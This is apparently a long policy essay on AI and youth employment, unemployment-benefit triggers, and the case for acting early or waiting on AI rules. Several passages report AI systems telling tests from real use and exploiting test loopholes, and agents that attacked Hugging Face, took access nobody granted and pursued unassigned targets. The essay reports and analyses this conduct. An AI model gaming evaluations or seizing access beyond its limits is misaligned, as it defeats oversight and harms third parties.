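The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used ADP payroll records to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at US firms. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

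The three economists found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The economists do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners from a distance, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around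 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming also favours the remote-work explanation, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

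The two studies are hard to reconcile, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work and still found a gap. But the studies measured different things, and Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, while the gap in the payroll data kept widening into 2026. The cause matters for policy because companies can learn to manage remote beginners better, but, as Lambert and Schindler accept, governments would need stronger remedies if AI is the main cause.

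Unemployment figures show little sign of an AI shock to graduates. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Employ America adds that graduates were losing ground to other workers for years before AI spread, and that only 3.7% of firms reported using it in September 2023. But unemployment figures can miss the harm that appears in the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and waits tables instead counts as employed.

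### Could officials see a bigger shock coming?

The 3.7% figure comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the government's most regular source on AI use by firms. The bureau changed its AI question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes, so figures from before and after are hard to compare. The share of firms that use AI also doesn't show how many people they have stopped hiring.

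President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to set up a research hub that would publish regular analyses and plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* reported that in spring 2026 the department still expected to open the hub in "the coming months". Whether the hub has since opened is unclear. Britain set up a similar monitoring body, the AI and the Future of Work Unit, in January 2026.

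Two Senate bills, neither of which has become law, would collect data from employers on how AI affects jobs. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Josh Hawley, would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs. A second Warner bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, would rely on voluntary reporting, and its supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. Companies that have cut many jobs are probably the least likely to volunteer.

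New York's experience suggests that even compulsory questions may not get useful answers. Since 2025 the state has asked employers that announce mass layoffs whether AI played a part. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no notice in the first year cited AI. Yet the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts for which employers cited AI in the first 11 months of 2026, 21% of the total. Some companies may blame AI in public because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, and others may avoid mentioning it on an official form. Connecticut began to require similar notices in October, and California will follow in July 2027.

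Layoff notices would also miss the pattern in the payroll data, which is that companies are hiring fewer beginners. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require firms with more than 50 employees to estimate how many positions they had left unfilled because of AI. It was still awaiting the governor's decision in late July, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). These estimates will be rough, because managers often have several reasons for not replacing someone. Counts of lost jobs can also overstate the disruption. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that losses show up before the new jobs do.

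### What could governments expand?

The costs below are illustrations for a million people, except in the last two rows, and the lead times are rough.

| Measure | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 more weeks of unemployment benefit at $450 a week | $11.7 billion | Weeks if the law and computer systems are ready, otherwise many months |
| Wage insurance, up to $10,000 each over two years | Up to $10 billion | A year or more |
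| Retraining at $10,000 each | $10 billion | Months for existing courses, years for good new ones |
| Ending immediate tax write-offs for AI data centres | Raises about $3 billion a year | The next tax year after a law passes |
| A yearly payment of $1,000 to every US resident | About $340 billion a year | Decades, if a public fund has to earn the money |

**Unemployment insurance.** Regular US benefits usually last up to 26 weeks. A federal-state programme adds weeks in downturns, but Senator Bennet's office (2024) complains that it starts slowly and that Congress has to pass a new law when a downturn is severe. In March 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, partly because many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's wages. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion of the pandemic benefits was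 lost to fraud. These problems are a strong reason to repair the system before the next emergency, whether or not AI causes it.

NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* estimates that each dollar of unemployment benefits adds $1.90 to economic growth in a downturn. NELP campaigns for workers. The effect would be smaller if AI displaced people while the rest of the economy boomed.

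In October Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. It would also pay a jobseeker's allowance to people outside the regular system and give up to 26 more weeks of support to workers who retrain after technology displaces them (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Senate. Its chances improved after the midterms, and Wyden will chair the Senate's tax committee from January, but President Trump can still veto it.

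The United States has tried **wage insurance** on a small scale. Workers aged 50 or over who lost jobs to foreign trade could receive half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would have received the full amount. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit, and found that those eligible returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. They estimate that the scheme paid for itself. But Congress let the wider trade programme lapse in 2022. Officials also had to certify that trade had caused each group of layoffs, and proving that AI had caused layoffs would be even harder. Wage insurance also would not help graduates who have no earlier wage to insure.

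The Trump administration has put most of its effort into retraining. It plans to spend up to $224 million on as many as 56 state and territory hubs for AI skills (Smith, 2026, *DOL, NSF Partner on AI-Ready Workforce Initiative*). That is about $4 million per hub, enough to advise employers and colleges but not to retrain many people.

Job-training programmes have a mixed record. In a large randomised trial of federal job services in the 2010s, access to training funds did not measurably raise people's earnings within 30 months, although personal help with the job search did. Programmes that train screened applicants for a particular industry have done much better, raising earnings by 14 to 39% in the year after training. However, they are small and depend on knowing which jobs will still need people. Help for early-career workers is a safer choice. In *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain 2026), Rachel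 Lipson calls for such policies even if the AI shock turns out to be limited, and they would also be useful if remote work, rather than AI, is causing these workers' difficulties.

American companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income immediately. Thomson Reuters reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants to change the write-off rules so that the tax code no longer favours automation over workers. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that immediate deduction is neutral. That argument has some merit because employers also deduct wages immediately, but they pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages and no such tax on software.

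Warner's proposal to end the write-off for AI data centres would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). That would pay for 26 extra weeks of benefits for only about 255,000 people a year. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that Wyden would also tax data centres' revenue, at a rate he has not set, and that Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10%. A 10% tax on revenue would take all the profit of a data centre that earns $10 million on revenue of $100 million. A tax on profits would avoid this, but companies can move profits abroad more easily than buildings.

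**Public stakes in AI income.** If AI moves a lot of income from wages to the owners of companies, a government could take shares in those companies and pay the returns to everyone. Alaska has done something similar with oil, creating a fund in 1976 and paying the first dividend in 1982. Economists have found no fall in overall employment as a result. A national fund would be difficult because of its scale. At a 4% annual payout, it would need $8.5 trillion to pay every American $1,000 a year. A single source of income can also be unreliable. For example, the US government's cut of H200 chip sales in China had not materialised by April 2026.

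### How could an automatic trigger go wrong?

Congress could make an if-then commitment to lengthen benefits once a chosen statistic passes a limit. Wyden's draft uses overall unemployment, which would respond slowly to a shock confined to some occupations. If a fifth of workers were in the most exposed occupations and unemployment among everyone else stayed at 4%, unemployment in the exposed occupations would have to reach 26.5% before the overall rate hit 8.5% (0.2 × 26.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.5).

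A trigger tied to the exposed occupations would react sooner. Let u be their average unemployment rate over the latest three months, and let m be the lowest such average in the previous 12 months. Benefits go from 26 to 52 weeks when

u − m ≥ 1 percentage point

If the unemployment rate has been 3% for a year and then rises by 0.2 points a month from January, it reaches 4% in May. Its three-month average doesn't reach 4% until June, and the government publishes June's figures in early July. By then, someone who lost a job at the start of January has just used up 26 weeks of benefits, so the trigger is barely in time.

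If the rate rises by 0.05 points a month, the average is never more than 0.6 points above its low of the past year. The trigger therefore never fires, even though unemployment in these occupations doubles to 6% in five years.

Congress could catch a slow rise by comparing the unemployment rate with a fixed year, such as 2022. But then anything that raises unemployment can set off the trigger. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points for the least exposed. A trigger set at 0.75 points would have gone off, although AI was probably not the cause. Subtracting the rise among the least exposed would have prevented this mistake. But it could also hide a real shock, because displaced office workers may take jobs that would have gone to others, which raises unemployment in both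 groups.

States run unemployment insurance, so Congress might want a separate trigger for each state, but the monthly household survey samples too few workers per state for that. If the survey reaches about 50,000 workers, an average state has roughly 200 in the fifth of workers most exposed to AI. With a true unemployment rate of 3%, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200), or about 1.2 percentage points, so chance alone would often move the measured rate by more than the trigger requires.

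A smaller first step would make false alarms cheaper. If the trigger added only 13 weeks, a false alarm in which 200,000 people used all of them would cost about $1.2 billion. Congress could reserve the other 13 weeks for a larger rise. None of this would help most of the young people in the payroll data. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never worked isn't counted under any occupation and cannot set off the trigger. Most such people don't qualify for regular unemployment benefits either. A trigger for them would have to track hiring or employment among 22–25-year-olds and pay for something else, such as apprenticeships or a jobseeker's allowance.

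## Is it better to act early or to wait for evidence?

Congress can pass an automatic trigger for unemployment benefits now and pay only if jobs disappear. Few other measures separate the decision from the cost this clearly, so governments usually have to choose between acting on little evidence and acting late. Early action is easiest to justify for things that take years to build and would be useful in many scenarios, such as testing bodies, reporting duties and expert staff. Detailed rules about particular kinds of model are the hardest to justify early, because developers may be building something different by the time the rules apply.

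### Two versions of the dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't foresee what a technology will do until many of them use it. By then companies and jobs depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The rental gap in the chip controls is a small example. When BIS could have closed it easily, hardly anyone could have predicted how large the rentals would become.

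Collingridge's own remedy was to introduce technologies by trial and error, in small steps, with flexible designs and widely spread decisions, so that mistakes would do little harm and everyone could learn from them. That works only if the technology changes slowly enough for people to learn from each step before taking the next.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Officials may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts guided the report, which recommends no particular policy.

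Collingridge worried mostly about losing the power to change course, and research can't restore that power. Research can provide some of the missing evidence, but a government that waits for it may learn less than it expects. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep what they know private.

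Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The report covered work published before December 2025 and judged that existing systems could not yet permanently escape human control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI contained them, so the judgement may have been right, but it gave officials little warning of what agents would do seven months later.

### A simple decision rule

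A government that acts now pays a cost c. If it waits, it pays only if the danger appears, so the expected cost of waiting is

q(c′ + mB)

where q is the chance that the danger appears, c′ is the cost of acting later, m is the chance that later is too late, and B is the benefit the government then loses. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that c = 10, q = 0.3, c′ = 15, m = 0.5 and B = 100. Waiting costs 0.3 × (15 + 50) = 19.5, so the government should act. If m is only 0.1, waiting costs 0.3 × (15 + 10) = 7.5, and the government should wait. The danger is equally likely and equally bad in both cases. The only difference is how likely a late response is to fail, and the choice switches when m is about 0.18.

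This assumes that an early measure will suit the danger that eventually appears. Suppose instead that it does so only with probability f and is otherwise useless. The government then pays 10 now and, with probability 1 − f, still faces the full cost of waiting. Acting early pays only if

10 + (1 − f) × 19.5 < 19.5

which means that f must exceed 10 ÷ 19.5, or about 0.51. A bad rule can also be worse than useless. If one that doesn't fit costs another 10 to live with or repeal, f has to exceed about 0.68.

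The government could also prepare without acting. For a cost of 2, it might hire experts, draft a law and require companies to report incidents, and so cut m from 0.5 to 0.2. Preparing then costs 2 + 0.3 × (15 + 20) = 12.5. An early measure that is certain to fit is cheaper, at 10, but one with a 70% chance of fitting costs 15.85. With these numbers, preparing is the best choice unless f, the chance that the early measure fits, is above about 0.87.

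Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Nobody has similar past cases or a precise model from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, whereas an insurer has records of past car accidents and a poker player has the rules of the game. Forecasters' estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. It may even be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk.

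The rule's result depends heavily on the values chosen. If q is 0.01 instead of 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.65, and acting looks like a mistake. Someone who wants to act can then raise B to 10,000, which brings the expected loss to about 50. Officials should not choose a policy by assigning numbers to these variables, but the rule can help them identify what people disagree about. Arguments about AI policy are mostly about q, which nobody can measure, although m and f often matter as much. Officials can investigate m by asking how long it takes to hire a team or pass a law, and f by asking whether a measure would still work if AI developed differently.

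### Why act before the evidence is in?

The Trump administration has provided some of the best evidence for building institutions early. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Fourteen months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the model's hacking abilities worried officials so much that they opposed Anthropic's plan to give it to 120 companies instead of about 50, and began to discuss government reviews before release. They already had a civilian testing centre because the Biden administration had founded one in 2023, when no model had such abilities. The episode is weaker evidence for early rules, because the worst did not happen even though Trump had revoked the order that required safety reports. But it was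 avoided only because Anthropic chose to hold the model back.

Laws take longer to make than testing centres, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If that pace held, agents would handle tasks about 27 times as long after three years. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the European Commission's proposal to its entry into force. In his June essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, but a government can slow down after preparing too early more easily than it can catch up after preparing too late.

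Some losses are also permanent. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Marsh points out that an agreement with China would become harder to verify with each year of delay, because there will be more chips in the world and China will make more of its own. Governments agreed in the Rio Declaration of 1992 that in such cases, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The cost-effectiveness condition leaves most of the argument unresolved, however, because opponents of an early rule usually say that it would cost more than it saves.

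The most prominent recent call to act comes from a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He was persuaded by two developments. AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued targets that nobody had given them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is his own judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

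Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

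Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone much, and researchers would have learned very little from them. Today's models can teach researchers a lot, so he thinks "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about research, but it doesn't apply to institutions. Evaluators with experience inside companies and a legal basis for companies to coordinate would both be more useful now if someone had started on them in 2023. Amodei accepts that laws take time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

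Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test rather than after a release.

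By November, Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, and pacing in general. He still calls a pause or a stop infeasible and undesirable. To enforce a speed limit, regulators would need to measure how fast AI is improving. Counting chips would not measure this, so they would need people inside the companies, which may be why the evaluators come first in his plan.

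### Why wait?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Buchanan, who saw nothing wrong with having no detailed plan for 2027. They expect AI to change society much as electricity or the internet did, as organisations slowly adopt it. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the expected timing as "over decades". If that is right, governments will usually have time to see problems and respond, and m is small.

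Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Measurements can't settle a forecast of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the same way. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues aims its makers never intended, in the same class as the asteroid. The true risk might be zero, and research could show whether it is. They see this as a reason to fund research before restricting anyone.

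But astronomers could safely wait because the asteroid was years away and watching it did not bring it closer, whereas developers learn what dangerous models do largely by building them. The essay argues that an AI system has to prove itself in less important work before anyone lets it make serious decisions, so its makers will notice bad behaviour early and redesign it. The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this argument. OpenAI did find out what its agents had done and contain them, but the agents had taken access to another company's systems that nobody had decided to give them.

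Another objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop AI restricts people in this way, whereas public funding for better computer security does not. The principle is attractive but does not settle much by itself, because a developer whose model might hack other people's computers also imposes a risk on them, which they may reasonably reject.

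Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the Knight First Amendment Institute series still recommends resilience, which means taking steps now to limit the damage from shocks nobody can predict. These steps include expert staff in government, early warning systems, duties to report harm, protection for whistleblowers, and better defences for the software that attackers target. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that institutions will have to react nimbly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 could support nearly all of this. The remaining dispute is mainly about restrictions: licences, export controls and bans on open models.

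The essay is less cautious than it sounds, because it recommends more open models and more competition among developers while admitting that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Its safeguard is that policymakers should stay ready to change course. They can stop encouraging the release of open models, but they can't retrieve the ones already released. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens accepts that the job market will probably still be recognisable in 2035 but thinks this is the wrong test, because AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology. This possibility is a reason to avoid irreversible steps, even for people who expect slow change.

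**Incumbents.** Early rules can protect the companies that are already ahead, since they can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, and David Sacks accused safety advocates of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this worry because they think having only a few powerful developers is dangerous in itself and leaves society with single points of failure. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies, as California and New York do from their most demanding requirements. Companies that grow past the limit lose the exemption, but by then they can afford to comply.

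A government that can review models before release can abuse that power to favour its friends. Platformer notes that critics fear the Trump administration would block models it considers "woke", or demand favours from developers. Waiting does not remove this danger, because a government that acquires the power in a panic will probably set weaker limits on it. Published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would reduce the danger more than waiting would.

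Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Trump's argument is a serious objection to a long halt by one country, but it is weaker against modest rules because Chinese models are still months behind American ones. A 30-day review would use up some of that lead for the model under review, but the developer could keep training the next one. Amodei's answer to Chinese competition is to combine pacing with stricter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation.

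### What if modest steps are far too little?

Klein, by contrast, complained to Buchanan that the government's measures were far too small given the forecasts. Alberto notes that some readers of Amodei's essay drew the same conclusion about pacing and want to stop the technology entirely.

Under the decision rule, a measure can be worth taking and still be inadequate. Suppose a reporting duty costs 1 and removes a tenth of the expected cost of 19.5. It saves 1.95, so a government should adopt it, but an expected cost of 17.55 remains. Supporters of modest measures often defend them by showing that they save more than they cost, while critics are asking about the expected cost that remains.

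The case for acting early does not automatically justify larger steps. A ban or a government takeover of AI companies would be far more burdensome than a reporting duty, and people who doubt the forecasts have good reason to resist it. Such a step may also be less likely to suit the danger that arises. Nationalising the AI industry would suit a world in which reckless companies are the main danger, but it would be a disaster if the main danger were a government with too much power. Many people alarmed by the forecasts therefore disagree about what drastic action to take.

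The critics are right that an official's plans should be consistent with their forecasts. An official who says that AGI will probably arrive by 2028 should be able to name the large measures that would then be needed and say what would make the government adopt them. Buchanan's humility is a fair reason for not having chosen a plan, but a government should still have drafted several.

### Can a government decide now and act later?

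Under an if-then commitment, a developer or regulator chooses a "tripwire", a capability that would make a model much more dangerous. If a model has that capability, the developer must delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent users from getting such help. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not release or keep the model.

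The commitment is attractive because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the future. Someone who thinks the capability is close expects safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay only for some tests. In the decision rule, the government avoids most of c unless the danger appears, and it lowers m by deciding in advance what to do.

The answer depends heavily on what tests can show. The ideal test would give untrained people a model and basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can use harmless substitutes, but such studies take months and cost a lot. Most tests instead ask a model questions about biology or chemistry. If a model does badly even though testers tried hard to get its best performance, it probably couldn't give capable help with making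 a weapon, but a high score doesn't establish that it could.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This is encouraging because the companies acted without waiting for proof. But they wrote their own tripwires and judged their own results. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published or updated frameworks of this kind, but most were voluntary, and a company can rewrite such a framework when it becomes inconvenient.

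A tripwire also has to leave enough time to put a safeguard in place. If that takes a government or developer a year, and AI's cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, those capabilities would grow about sixfold in the meantime (2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9). The tripwire would have to be set at about a sixth of the dangerous level, where many people would call it a false alarm. Faster institutions would allow a later tripwire, which is another reason to build them before people agree about the danger.

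The short online essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment that a cautious person would have written in 2020, to pause if AI showed what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly, so companies should pause. The essay is a fair warning that people get used to things that would once have alarmed them. But the imagined commitment names no safeguard that would end the pause, which shows why the wording matters. Another short essay, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, would turn such commitments into an agreement between states. It raises the worry that countries would "race to the brink" and hope they could stop there. Each country would gain by stopping last, so the treaty would need inspectors in place before any country reached the point where it had to stop.

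With a sunset clause, a government instead acts now, and the law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. This limits the harm from a rule that turns out not to fit. Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress on AGI that could last two years, with power to summon company leaders and obtain confidential information. It would restrict nobody and would end by default. But sunset clauses can also end good measures, as happened with American wage insurance.

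Regular reviews avoid this problem, because the rule stays in force while officials revise it. Xavier suggests reviewing public bodies' AI rules every three or six months, along with any incidents, near misses and changes in the models. Most legislatures could not work at that speed, so they would have to let an agency make the changes, and people who distrust the agency will object.

Officials need evidence to review a policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, asks policymakers to get frontier developers to report more, because the reports would help research on the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want officials to judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it produces. A reporting duty makes sense under almost any forecast, because it helps officials learn of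 a real danger sooner and gives them better grounds for leaving developers alone if there is none.

### Is it easier to adapt than to restrict?

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI models become less effective as more people can build them. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wanted to control every model with a given ability would have to watch more and more companies, and eventually individuals. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses all questions about viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

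They recommend adaptation as a complement: changing the rest of society so that a given AI capability does less harm. Using the example of a criminal who has AI write convincing emails to steal a company's secrets, they distinguish three points at which to intervene:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful act harder or riskier, for instance by hiding staff contact details or punishing the criminals.
- **Defence** makes it less likely to succeed, through staff training, warning tools and tight limits on who can open sensitive files.
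- **Remedy** reduces the damage after it succeeds. The company might keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't tell which to trust.

Adaptation measures also protect against threats other than AI. Hospitals with good backups can recover from a flood or from an attack, whether by a person, a criminal group or an AI system. That makes adaptation attractive to people who disagree about AI, and it overlaps heavily with what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. But it is hard to see how adaptation could remedy a pandemic that has already killed millions, and Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that it can replace restrictions.

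The two approaches also depend on each other, because early restriction gives people time to adapt. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, selected organisations could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The restriction could not be permanent, since open models catch up with closed ones within months. Defenders may have only that long to finish their repairs, and many hospitals and local governments need longer to replace old software. Early restriction is therefore most useful where people are using the time to adapt, and they have to start before the dangerous model exists.

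### What happened to two early rules?

The compute thresholds in Biden's executive order (10^26 operations) and the EU's AI Act (10^25) made sense when they were written. Developers were improving their models mostly by training larger ones on more data, and a developer can calculate the number of operations before a training run begins.

Training compute has since become a worse guide to a model's capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it use more compute when it answers. As Xavier argues, a rule tied only to the scale of training will therefore miss part of what makes a model capable. Such a rule can also miss models that are trained more efficiently. If better methods alone cut the compute needed for a given performance tenfold in two years, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations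 would need only 10^25 and drop below the American threshold. Cheaper hardware, which accounts for some of the fall in GPT-3's cost, does not change the number of operations. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3, so a threshold at GPT-3's level would have gone from covering one organisation to 29 in four years.

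Legislators had foreseen some of this. The European Commission can change the Act's threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it. California's SB 53 kept Biden's figure of 10^26 but counts the compute a developer uses to refine the model later, and it requires a state agency to recommend updates every year. Executive Order 14409 relies on tests of a model's cyber abilities instead. These tests measure the danger more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Compute thresholds have thus worked tolerably as a first filter, but they are a poor test on their own. Biden's rule ended because Trump revoked the whole order, not because the number was out of date.

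The EU's duties for "high-risk" AI cover systems that help decide, for instance, whom to hire or who gets a loan, as well as AI that keeps products such as machines safe. Providers must manage the risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system. The Commission proposed these duties in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024 and set deadlines of August 2026 for most uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

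On 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amending law postponed both. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 months and one year. The Commission had proposed a delay mainly because the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready. The EU had passed its law early, but these duties gave people there no early protection because writing the standards was the slowest part of the work.

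Supporters of waiting can point out that the duties date from before ChatGPT, and that lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the bill. Those later rules took effect on time, in August 2025. Supporters of early action can reply that the EU could add them quickly because it already had a bill to add them to. The amending law also introduced a ban, which applies from December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. There was already plenty of evidence of that harm, and legislators didn't need new standards to forbid it.

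The postponement was sensible if companies really could not have known how to comply. But a company that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little over a competitor that bet on a delay, and both will remember this as the new deadline of December 2027 approaches.
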